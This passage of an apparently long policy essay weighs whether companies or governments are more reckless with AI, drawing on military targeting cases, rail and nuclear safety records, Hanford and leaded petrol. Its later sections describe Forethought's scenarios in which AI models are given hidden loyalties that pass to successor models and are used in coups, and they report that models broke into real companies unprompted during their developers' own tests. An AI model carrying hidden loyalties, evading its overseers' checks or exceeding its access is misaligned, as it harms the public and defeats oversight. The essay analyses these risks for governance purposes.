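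Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" in February, before Anthropic's deadline. Google reportedly agreed to similar wording in April, with a statement that its AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. OpenAI had already removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google had dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

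The episode is therefore evidence of greater caution in one firm, but only weak evidence about the industry. Technology trade associations, including CCIA, supported Anthropic in court, but their members mainly want assurance that the government won't blacklist them over a contract term. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief for Anthropic, but they did so in a personal capacity, and their employers had more to lose. Anthropic's refusal put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, and any rival that also refused would have faced the same threat. Because the Pentagon could choose the least demanding supplier, a government customer was encouraging the race to the bottom that economists describe.

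Anthropic's caution was also narrow. Its surveillance limit protected only Americans, and it objected to autonomous weapons because today's models are unreliable, not because it thought such weapons wrong in principle.

Other suppliers have sometimes limited an army's use of their products. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit that had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its cloud, but only after The Guardian and its Israeli partners had reported the surveillance. A supplier that can't or doesn't check how a customer uses its services has to depend on journalists to find out.

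### Choosing targets in Gaza

Israel's army has publicly acknowledged using a system called the Gospel to help produce targets in Gaza. The most serious allegations concern another system, Lavender, which scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army had checked a sample, found that about 10% of the names were wrong and approved the system anyway.

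One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check could catch a woman the system had flagged by mistake, but not a man with no connection to Hamas. Another system alerted the army when a target entered his family's home. The officers said that early in the war, the rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant.

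The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders weighed the expected civilian harm from each strike. Outsiders have not been able to check the 10% figure or count how many people on the list the army attacked. But the officers had taken part in the work, and their accounts were detailed and broadly consistent.

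If they were right, a 10% error rate across the whole list of 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. Checking each name for 20 seconds takes about 200 hours in total. Checking each for an hour would take 100 analysts, working 40 hours a week, just over nine weeks. Even in a war, that is a small burden compared with thousands of people being wrongly marked for death, as long as the longer check would have caught a good share of the errors. Knowing the error rate and still choosing the 20-second check would be reckless, and more plainly so than any decision by a supplier in the Pentagon dispute. The civilian deaths that commanders expected and accepted are a separate question, because the army caused them knowingly and a more accurate system would not have prevented them.

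### Choosing targets in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. The Pentagon was still using Claude because the order allowed six months to phase it out. The Washington Post reported that the Maven Smart System, Palantir targeting software that incorporated Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. According to Fox News, the US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and said that humans made the final decisions.

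The military has not published an error rate for Maven in that war. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one army corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, which fell below 30% in snow. Those figures are weak evidence of Maven's accuracy in Iran, because the software has changed a lot since then and recognising a tank in an image is a different task from ranking targets. But they show that the army knew early on that people needed to check Maven's work.

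A human decision is a weak safeguard when the person relies on the same bad information as the machine. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, killing more than 150 people according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found that the United States hit the school because officers used outdated data on the site, which had once been part of a neighbouring naval base. The newspaper did not attribute the mistake to AI. But an officer who approves a target from a list that software has drawn up from old data could make the same mistake, and would have less time to notice it if the software proposes hundreds of targets a day.

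Anthropic's contract did not address this danger. It prohibited weapons that attack without human approval, but it allowed the military to use Claude to suggest whom or what to attack, and it didn't specify how long a person must spend checking each suggestion. An officer who approved each target Claude suggested after 20 seconds would have complied with both limits Anthropic fought to keep.

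## What does the record of other dangerous industries show?

Governments and companies are easier to compare in power plants, hospitals, waterworks and railways than in AI, because both have run them, often under the same safety rules. An air force that uses AI to pick targets and a company that sells a chatbot do such different work that it's hard to say which is more careless. The older industries also have decades of records, which AI does not.

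### Public and private owners under the same law

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities under two American laws. The Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18% government-owned) from 2000 to 2011. The Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities (89% public) from 2010 to 2013.

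They expected public facilities to break the rules more often. A public manager who needs a new filter has to get the money from politicians, while a private one can more easily pass the cost on to customers. Regulators also have weaker threats to use against a public body, because the public pays its fines and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can't put the US Navy out of business. After allowing for differences such as size and local poverty, the study found that public facilities did break the rules more often.

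| Type of violation | Extra violations under public ownership | Increase relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | about 1 more facility in 100 each year | 9% |
| Serious breach of the Clean Air Act | about 1 more facility in 100 each year | 20% |
| Contaminated or wrongly treated water | 0.02 per utility each year | 14% |
| Failure to test water or report results | 0.18 per utility each year | 29% |

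These gaps are small. A public water utility would commit one more health violation every 50 years than a similar private one, and one more testing or reporting violation every five or six years. The testing gap is better evidence about management, since a utility may have to draw from a dirty river but can always take samples on time. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant. Wallsten and Kosec concluded in an earlier study of water systems that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro argue that the study's detailed results broadly match their own.

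Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that had broken the Clean Air Act. They seemed slightly more lenient with public bodies in two other respects, but those differences could be due to chance.

A violation isn't necessarily reckless. A manager may know about the danger but be unable to remove it because politicians refused a request for money to buy a new filter. In that case, the politicians may be the reckless ones.

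### Railways before and after privatisation

From April 1994 the British government split British Rail into about 100 organisations and privatised them. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, examined almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003, along with the most important non-fatal ones. Accident rates had already been falling for decades under public ownership, so a before-and-after comparison would have favoured the private companies. Evans therefore extended British Rail's downward trend past 1994 and compared the privatised railway's record with it. OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which Evans also wrote, gives the figures for the nine or ten years after privatisation.

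| Type of accident | Expected from British Rail's trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as someone struck by a train | 319 | 209 |
| Fatal train collisions and derailments | 10.8 | 9 |
| Fatal collisions with road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | 1,146 | 915 |

The gaps in the top and bottom rows are unlikely to be due to chance, but the other two could be. The same method gives a similar result for Japan, which privatised its national railway in 1987. Japan then had 331 train accidents, compared with the 452 predicted from the earlier trend, though that gap could also be due to chance. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) concludes that the results are strong evidence that privatisation did not make either railway more dangerous, but does not claim that it made them safer.

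Critics of privatisation point to Ladbroke Grove in London, where 31 people died in October 1999 after a driver passed a red signal. Drivers had passed that signal at red eight times in the previous six years. The writer Christian Wolmar argued that neither this crash nor the one at Hatfield a year later would have happened under British Rail. Evans accepts that this is plausible but replies that British Rail might have had other crashes instead, which nobody can now identify. That is a good answer to a claim about the overall accident rate. But eight warnings at one signal can be evidence of recklessness, which a national accident rate can't establish or rule out.

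The Railway Inspectorate, which regulated safety, also grew both before and after privatisation, from about 35 staff in the 1980s to about 70 at privatisation and 200 by 2006. Some of the credit for the private railway's record may therefore belong to the government.

Evidence to the contrary is scarce, partly because few people have looked for it. The OECD describes a review in which Egan and colleagues searched more than 13,000 titles for evidence on how privatisation affects health and safety in developed countries. They found only 11 usable studies and no robust evidence of more injuries after privatisation, but the most rigorous study found more stress-related illness among employees after a privatised company cut jobs.

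### Reactors that had to earn their keep

From the late 1990s, utilities that charged regulated prices sold about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors to independent producers, which sold electricity at market prices. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (Karney, 2019) reports that most of the sellers were investor-owned companies. The sales are therefore evidence of what happens when a private owner has a stronger incentive to make a profit, not of how private and public ownership compare.

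*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that weren't. As an invented example, suppose incidents fell from 10 a year to 6 at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the unsold ones. The sales would get credit only for the extra fall of 2, because whatever helped the unsold reactors probably helped the sold ones too.

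Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. Fires, unplanned power changes, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell, although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors also produced much more electricity. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of profit every day it is shut. Hausman suggests that this gave the new owners a reason to maintain their plants well, whereas a regulated utility could recover its costs from customers.

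The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis for unplanned emergency shutdowns, correcting what they considered problems with the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their result doesn't show that the profit motive made reactors less safe.

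Other studies look at oversight instead of ownership. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) found that American reactors that waited 1% longer for an operating licence later reported about 0.4% fewer minor safety incidents. In 1971, a court ruling forced a broader environmental review. Reactors licensed before the ruling had waited 21 months on average, while those under review at the time waited 46. If longer waits caused the drop in incidents, waiting 46 months instead of 21 would mean about 27% fewer, but Benson cautions that the data can't establish the cause.

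Proximity to the regulator may matter too. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, by Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, found more incidents at American nuclear plants farther from the regulator's regional office, even though inspectors work at every plant. But *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, by Bizet, Bonev and Leveque, found that local monitoring in France made operators better at reporting problems but had little or no direct effect on safety.

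### Hanford

Averages don't show the worst cases. One of the worst on the government side is Hanford, a site in Washington State that made plutonium for American nuclear weapons from 1944 until the late 1980s. The Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency, took it over from the army in 1947, set the production targets, wrote the safety rules and decided what to keep secret. Private contractors, first DuPont and then General Electric, ran the site, but the government promised to cover their liabilities.

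Extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel released radioactive iodine, which settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland. Hanford released more than 700,000 curies of it, mostly by the end of 1947. The main precaution was to wait before processing the fuel, because half of this iodine decays every eight days, but during the war officials could argue that they had no time.

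That excuse was much weaker in December 1949, when Hanford deliberately processed fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days instead of the usual 90 or so. The usual wait would have cut the radioactive iodine in the fuel by a factor of about 600, but the air force wanted a radioactive cloud to test instruments for detecting Soviet plutonium factories. The experiment released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine, and nobody warned the neighbours. A later federal study did not find more thyroid disease among people with higher estimated doses, but those estimates are uncertain. The decision was reckless whether or not anyone became ill, because officials chose to expose families who had no say and could not protect themselves.

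Hanford also stored liquid waste in underground tanks. In 1948 an advisory board warned the commission that its waste disposal methods would create very serious problems if continued for decades. Workers suspected leaks by the late 1950s. In 1973 one tank leaked about 115,000 gallons over about seven weeks before anyone acted on the readings. Cleaning up the site will probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

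The commission, the president or Congress could have stopped all this. Benson recounts that Congress broke up the commission in the 1970s, on the grounds that an agency promoting nuclear power should not also regulate its safety. But the new regulator took over civilian reactors, not Hanford, and the weapons sites largely continued to police themselves. Most local people learned about the iodine only in 1986, when campaigners and journalists got the Department of Energy to release 19,000 pages of records. In 1989 the department signed a clean-up agreement that the EPA and the state could enforce. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that sovereign immunity protected the department from fines for past violations of waste laws, and Congress then changed the law on hazardous waste.

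### Leaded petrol

In 1921 a General Motors researcher, Thomas Midgley, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. The company knew that alcohol worked too, but it could patent the lead additive. A scientist at the US Public Health Service warned in 1922 that the additive could be a serious menace to public health. Sales began in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and other workers died at plants in Ohio and at DuPont's works.

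The companies therefore knew that the additive could kill the people who made it. They did not know how much exhaust fumes would harm everyone else, and they didn't have to find out before selling the additive. After a public conference in 1925, a government committee examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but said that research should continue because harm might take longer to appear. The government left most of that research to the industry. For about 40 years the leading expert was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the additive. Kehoe insisted that critics prove harm before anyone restricted the product.

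In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. The EPA ordered refiners in 1973 to reduce lead in petrol. Manufacturers sued, and in 1976 the D.C. Circuit narrowly upheld the order, ruling that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of harm. Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. In 2021 Algeria, where a state-owned company refined the fuel, became the last country to stop selling it.

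| | Hanford | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Who had early warning | The Atomic Energy Commission, by 1948 | The companies and federal health officials, by 1922–24 |
| Who could have stopped it | The commission, the president or Congress | The companies or Congress, and later the EPA |
| What delayed action | Secrecy and military urgency | Profit and disputed evidence |
| When outsiders gained real control | 1989 | 1973 |
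| Delay from early warning | about 40 years | about 50 years |

The delays were similar, although Hanford's operation was secret and leaded petrol was sold openly. In both cases, the people who wanted to carry on controlled most of the evidence about the danger, the commission by classifying it and the lead companies by funding the research. Leaded petrol almost certainly harmed more people, because it spread around the world, but that doesn't show that its makers had worse judgement than Hanford's managers.

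### How much carries over to AI

The British study can't separate the effect of new owners from that of more inspectors. The public facilities Konisky and Teodoro studied faced the same rules as private ones, but regulators enforced them less strictly. Hausman's study comes closest to isolating one cause, because all the reactors had the same safety regulator. But Hausman stresses that the result depends on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, and might not hold if the rules became less strict. American AI developers face no regulation that strict, so the study offers little support for leaving them to the market.

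Profit also rewards safety less reliably in AI, because a developer often loses little when its model harms people who aren't its customers. In that respect AI misuse is more like leaded petrol than like a nuclear reactor, which earns nothing while it is shut. Competition also differs, because electricity producers compete on price and none can capture the whole market by being first. AI developers who believe they can are more like the bomb-makers at Hanford, who feared that Germany and then the Soviet Union would overtake them.

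States also take on work that companies don't. No company would have made plutonium for bombs without a government to buy it, and the Soviet state secretly developed biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. Hanford is therefore more relevant to military AI projects, which can also be urgent and secret, than to a benefits office's use of AI. Konisky and Teodoro's findings apply more to everyday uses, such as a public and a private hospital buying the same diagnostic software.

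Ordinary accident rates are an even weaker guide to catastrophes. After privatisation, Britain had slightly fewer fatal train collisions and derailments than expected, but they killed 59 people rather than the expected 39.6. Without one crash, at Ladbroke Grove, the death toll would have been 28, well below the expected number.

With rarer disasters, the record can be misleading for decades. Suppose new owners cut minor incidents at a reactor from 1 a year to 0.8, saving $1 million per incident avoided, but also double the yearly chance of a $200 billion meltdown from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. Each year, the change saves $0.2 million per reactor but adds $2 million of expected harm. It would still look like a success after 10 years at 50 reactors, because a researcher would see about 400 minor incidents instead of 500 and, with 99% probability, no meltdown.

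Minor faults at a nuclear plant can develop into major accidents, so fewer faults are some evidence of a safer plant. The link is weaker for AI, because a developer could stop its chatbot from flattering users or editing photos to undress strangers without making its next model less able to attack a power grid.

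## Should control go to whichever actor is less reckless?

Most people who ask whether companies or governments are more reckless with AI want to know who should be in charge of it. Someone who thinks companies are careless tends to want the state to take over, while someone who distrusts the state wants it to leave developers alone. Both usually rely on the same argument:

1. One side is more reckless with AI than the other.
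2. Control over AI can move from the more reckless side to the other.
3. The other side would stay just as careful once it had control.
4. Moving control would therefore make AI safer.

The record doesn't show that either companies or governments are more reckless in general. Robodebt was more clearly reckless than almost anything AI companies have done, but xAI's conduct over Grok's images was worse than the British institute's conduct over its hacking test. The answer depends on which company, which agency and which kind of harm. Even if someone proved that American developers make fewer unjustified decisions than American agencies, or the reverse, it wouldn't follow that control should go to the less reckless actor.

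### Moving control, and staying careful

Controlling AI requires legal authority, computers, model weights, and people who know how to train and test models. A law could transfer the first three from a company to a government quite quickly, but the government would still need engineers. It would probably hire the company's own or pay the company to keep operating the systems, as the Atomic Energy Commission paid General Electric to run Hanford. If the engineers' habits had made the company careless, the government would acquire those habits too.

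Moving control from the government to companies is less secure. A government can promise to leave AI alone, but it keeps the army, the police and the power to change the law, so it can break the promise. The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits shows how quickly a government can threaten to use such powers. Neither transfer restrains developers in other countries. If the United States took over every American lab, Chinese labs would continue their work, perhaps faster.

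The third premise, that the new holder would stay careful, is doubtful because how much care someone takes depends on how much of the harm they would bear, who their rivals are and who is watching, and a transfer changes all of these. A regulator loses little when a company launches a product late, but an agency that owned the product would be racing other states and could classify its mistakes. The Atomic Energy Commission approved its own release of radioactive iodine over farms to test some instruments, though it might well have stopped a private firm from doing the same.

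A company's good record may not carry over to government work either. If OpenAI ran a benefits office, it would not lose customers when it was slow to fix a mistake, and it would answer mainly to the officials who had hired it.

Even if the new holder stayed careful, the risk could rise, because risk also depends on how much harm the holder can do. To use invented figures, suppose a company in charge of AI had a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster that cost $10 billion. A government would have only a 1% chance, but its disaster would cost $50 billion because it also has an army and a police force. The expected harm would then be $500 million a year under the government, compared with $200 million under the company.

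### Amodei's ranking

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", equivalent to 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He ranks four kinds of actor that he thinks might use it to seize power, starting with the one that worries him most.

| Rank | Actor | Amodei's reasons |
|---|---|---|
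| 1 | China's Communist Party | Second only to the United States in AI, autocratic, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state |
| 2 | Democracies strong in AI | Have safeguards against turning the army on citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that leaders could get around them |
| 3 | Other autocracies with large datacenters | Can't build frontier models, but could seize the datacenters and use the AI running there |
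| 4 | AI companies | Have the models, the expertise and the users, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure |

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, admits in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that it is "somewhat awkward" for him to name AI companies as a danger. His ranking of dangerous actors suits Anthropic, because putting China first supports tighter controls on the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and these would hold back some of its competitors. Anthropic also recommends such controls in its scenarios for 2028. According to The Decoder, critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, finds it "curious" that AI companies come only fourth, behind autocracies that can't build frontier models.

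On the other hand, Amodei asked for close scrutiny of AI companies, including their ties to government. He also ranked democracies second while the American military was an Anthropic customer, and a month later Anthropic gave up that business rather than drop its last two limits. Amodei could be right despite his interest in the question, so his reasons for the ranking matter more than his motive.

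Amodei says that in ranking the actors he considered who has the most access to AI, who starts with the most political power and who has a history of repression. States will almost inevitably rank above companies on the last two. Companies would rank first on access alone, because they have each new model before anyone else. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how much political power matters once AI is very capable. If an army of drones can replace an army of soldiers, a company's lack of soldiers will protect the public less than it does now.

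China's place at the top is well supported as far as repression goes, since the authorities in Xinjiang have already used data systems to choose people for detention. It is less clear what other countries should do about it. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to the essay, argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers is "suicidally reckless". That is a good argument against a race in which both sides cut back on safety, because an accident could hurt everyone, whichever side has better intentions. It is a weaker argument against export controls, which might slow the rival without requiring anyone to hurry, although the rival could respond by taking more risks to catch up.

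The ranking concerns deliberate misuse by people who want power, so it doesn't show who is more reckless. The Dutch tax office posed no risk of overthrowing the state, but its carelessness still ruined thousands of families.

### How a small group could seize a country

People who plan a coup need accomplices. A president who wants to close the legislature needs soldiers to surround it and officials to keep governing afterwards, and many of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this obstacle even in established democracies. It describes three mechanisms, which heads of state and company leaders could use in different ways.

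| Mechanism | Head of state | Company leader |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one person | Has military AI obey the president even against the law | Replaces engineers with AI that follows the chief executive's orders |
| AI secretly loyal to one person | Would need help from inside a developer | Hides the loyalty in systems that the army later buys |
| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Demands it for national security, then uses it for surveillance, hacking or political strategy | Keeps it inside the company and uses it for hacking or building weapons |

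A head of state's most natural route to a coup is AI that is openly loyal to them. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey orders. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so some robots will obey an illegal order. A plotter wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene.

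A head of state could also replace civil servants with AI. Officials can delay an improper order, refuse it or tell a journalist about it, and AI trained only to obey would do none of these. AI would weaken strikes, since a government that didn't need workers could ignore a strike.

Secret loyalty suits a company leader better. A chief executive could replace most of the company's engineers with AI that follows instructions, then tell that AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would build it into the one after that. If the army later bought weapons designed or controlled by one of these models, the executive could use those weapons to seize power. The army would test them first, but a developer far ahead of everyone else might be the only organisation able to find the hidden loyalty. Forethought accepts that doing this to a prominent model in 2025 would have been very difficult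 without colleagues noticing, but the danger grows as AI does more of their work.

Exclusive access to advanced AI could help either a chief executive or a president seize power. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them, and those months matter more as progress speeds up. A chief executive could demand a version without safeguards, citing productivity, or a president could do so, citing security. Either could then use it to hack an army's robots. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries to break up a company that has become too powerful, and the chief executive orders its robot factories to build tiny drones that disable military and political leaders.

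*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise warns that an automated army could be taken over by people already in office, staff at the firms building it, or a foreign enemy. It adds that a leading company might build a new one.

All this requires AI much more capable than what existed when Forethought published its report in April 2025, and the military routes mostly require robot soldiers that no army has yet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power doesn't by itself show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone predicting one has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Forethought's explanation is that the usual means of correction is people refusing to cooperate, and AI would replace those people. That is convincing for an army of obedient robots, but much less so for a country where most soldiers are still human.

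Smaller attacks are more plausible in the near term. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a forum post, argues that models as good at hacking as Claude Mythos reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a government at a critical moment. Models have since broken into real companies without anyone asking them to, so the hacking capability is real. But disabling a ministry's computers is far easier than governing in its place.

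Forethought names both heads of state and leaders of AI projects as likely plotters and doesn't say which is the greater threat. A president starts with lawful command of the army but has to get the AI from someone else, while a chief executive starts with the AI but has no army. Giving the president control of the labs, or having the chief executive run the army's weapons systems, would therefore leave one person with both military power and AI.

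*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that a state hoping to win an AI race could be overthrown in a "snap coup" by whoever commanded the superintelligent system it had paid for. Such a system would be far more capable than people at everything. A law that gave control to "the government" might therefore in practice give it to a handful of people, and the government's past record would be little help in predicting what they would do.

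Forethought also thinks that merging all frontier development into one project would make a coup easier. No independent developer could check the project's models for secret loyalties, and without competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best models. If the army relied on the project for all its AI, one hidden flaw could affect every AI system the army had. Forethought concedes that a single project might ease the race between companies and guard model weights better, but those advantages have to be large to outweigh the extra risk of a coup.

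### Who is nearest to losing control of a system?

A coup is a form of misuse, in which people choose to do harm with AI. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish misuse from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers never intended. Misalignment can cause a disaster even if nobody wants power. Someone who fears misalignment more than misuse will probably worry about companies before states, because the most capable models exist first inside companies. A developer's staff may run a model for months, giving it access to the company's code and computers, before any outsider can test it.

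The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 support this view, because they happened during the companies' own tests. A state without a frontier model could not have been the first to make those mistakes. A government can still lose control of a model it borrows, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July, or of a weapon it buys. But somebody has usually used the model or weapon before, and the government can learn from what happened.

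Companies are nearest to the danger of losing control of AI because they train the models, but this does not necessarily mean they are careless about it. If a government took over the training, it would be nearest instead, and whether it kept better control would depend on its testing and on how honestly its staff reported problems. Secrecy might make that reporting worse. The view that companies are closest to losing control is therefore a good argument for letting outsiders inspect models before companies use them internally, but a weak argument for moving the same work into a ministry.

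The two dangers also overlap. In the LessWrong discussion *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argues that anyone who tried to seize power with AI would make it much easier for a misaligned system to seize power itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI with weapons and could hardly ask other people to monitor it. If that is right, people who worry mainly about misalignment have a reason to worry about ambitious presidents and executives too.

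### Two gatekeepers

Companies and governments can divide control, although the argument for moving it assumes that one side must have all of it. A government can review a model without owning it, and a company can refuse to build what a government asks for. An agency that can only block a release can't use the model to spy on people or command drones, so that power adds much less to the government's capacity for harm than ownership would.

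In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from later in 2026, Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he wants real checks on the power of both. Forethought, which doesn't sell AI, similarly wants contracts that let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous projects.

Suppose a firm would release 30% of the dangerous models it builds, because its tests miss the danger or its managers discount it, and would wrongly hold back 10% of the safe ones. Suppose also that a government agency reviewing the same models would approve 40% of the dangerous ones and wrongly block 20% of the safe ones. The agency makes both errors more often, so giving control to the more careful side would leave the firm in sole charge. With these invented figures, the results differ considerably depending on whose approval a release requires.

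| Who decides | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Firm alone | 30% | 10% |
| Agency alone | 40% | 20% |
| Both must approve, with independent errors | 12% | 28% |
| Both must approve, with coinciding errors | 30% | 20% |
| Either can approve, with independent errors | 58% | 2% |

If the errors are independent, the agency approves 40% of the 30% of dangerous models that the firm would release, so 12% get through. Adding the agency's check cuts dangerous releases by more than half, even though the agency is more careless than the firm. But safe models also have to pass both checks. The firm passes 90% of them and the agency passes 80% of those, so 72% get through and 28% don't.

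Sah and Stiglitz (1986) analyse this trade-off for organisations in general in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. They compare a hierarchy, in which every level must approve a project, with a "polyarchy", in which any one unit can approve it alone. If each of two reviewers approves a bad project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p) (*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, 1985). At p = 0.3, the hierarchy accepts 9% of bad projects and the polyarchy accepts 51%. The hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects, but it also rejects more good ones.

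An AI industry without a regulator resembles a polyarchy, because any firm can release a model without the others' approval. If two firms each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and each would independently release it 30% of the time, the chance that at least one does is 51%. Even if one firm never released its model, the chance would still be 30% because of its rival. A regulator that has to approve both models can reduce it further.

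### When a careless second check is worth having

A second check reduces dangerous releases if it stops any dangerous model that the first would have let through. Even an agency that decided by coin toss would do this. It would cut the share of dangerous models released from 30% to 15%, but it would also raise the share of safe models blocked from 10% to 55%. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) finds the same trade-off in committees, where requiring more members to agree prevents more bad approvals but also blocks more good projects.

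Whether the second check is worth having depends on how many models are dangerous and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous.

| Second check | Dangerous releases prevented | Extra safe models blocked | Extra safe models blocked per dangerous release prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency above | 1.8 | 16.2 | 9 |
| A lax agency that approves 90% of dangerous models and blocks 5% of safe ones | 0.3 | 4.05 | 13.5 |
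| A coin toss | 1.5 | 40.5 | 27 |

If wrongly blocking a safe model costs $50 million in lost benefits, the original agency is worth having when a dangerous release does more than $450 million of harm. The harm would have to exceed $675 million to justify the lax agency and $1.35 billion to justify the coin toss. A model that could help shut down hospitals might do more harm than all three thresholds, so even a poor check could be worthwhile for it. A new photo filter would do far less harm than any of them. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, the original agency would block 99 extra safe models for every dangerous release it prevented, and the harm would have to exceed $4.95 billion. This is a good reason to reserve the second check for the most capable models.

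The calculation also treats a blocked model as lost, but a firm can usually fix it or explain it and apply again. Wrongful blocks are therefore less harmful than the calculation suggests, provided the agency answers quickly. However, a check only on release would not stop a chief executive from misusing a model inside the company. The second gatekeeper would have to check models before the firm used them internally to guard against that.

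### When the gain disappears

If the agency makes the same mistakes as the firm, it adds nothing to safety. In the example, the firm wrongly approves 30% of dangerous models. If the 40% that the agency wrongly approves includes all of these, the two together still release 30%. They also block 20% of safe models, compared with 10% for the firm alone, so the public would be better off without the agency. If their errors coincided in half of cases and were independent in the rest, they would release 21% of dangerous models.

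The agency and the firm are likely to make the same errors when the agency reads the firm's test results instead of running its own tests, or when both use a test that a model can recognise. Using AI for the checks may not help. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei warns that developers across the industry train their models in similar ways, and that these methods "may fail in a correlated way". If an agency used one company's model to inspect another's, both models might have the same blind spot.

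Adding a second check can also make the people running the first one less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan described three ways adding guards can make a site less secure: one failure can disable all of them, each can leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer can take bigger risks. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of the three, including the shared failure. A simulation can't show how often this happens in real organisations, but the worry applies to AI firms too. If the firm in the example relied on the agency and began approving 75% of its dangerous models, the joint rate would be 40% of 75%, which is 30% again, so the public would be no safer than before the agency was involved.

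Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can also produce the same result. A captured agency approves whatever the firm wants to release, so the rate returns to 30%. The rate may then rise, because official approval reassures customers and may help the firm in court. If the firm responded by approving half of its dangerous models, the rate would rise to 50% while the public believed that somebody was checking. A captured agency could also protect established firms by being strict with newcomers, which would keep out safe models without making the established firms' models any safer.

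Political pressure can make the agency too lenient or too strict, depending on who owns the model. Suppose the agency approves 90% of dangerous models from a firm the president likes. That firm's dangerous releases fall only from 30% to 27%. If the agency also blocks 60% of safe models from a firm the president dislikes, 64% of that firm's safe models never reach the public. The risk is real in the United States, where a federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Amodei therefore wants any power to block a model to cover only a few specified dangers, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

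A government could even exploit the power without blocking any release. A firm that feared a refusal might drop its limits on surveillance to stay on good terms with officials. The government would then control how the firm's AI could be used, although the law only let it decide which models were safe to release.

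## Can companies be trusted to regulate themselves?

Self-regulation is the least drastic remedy. Companies write their own rules and enforce them alone or through an industry body. This needs no new law, and the rules can change as fast as the technology. But the people making the decisions still bear only part of the harm, so the main test is whether companies keep a rule once it becomes expensive.

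### How a safety framework works

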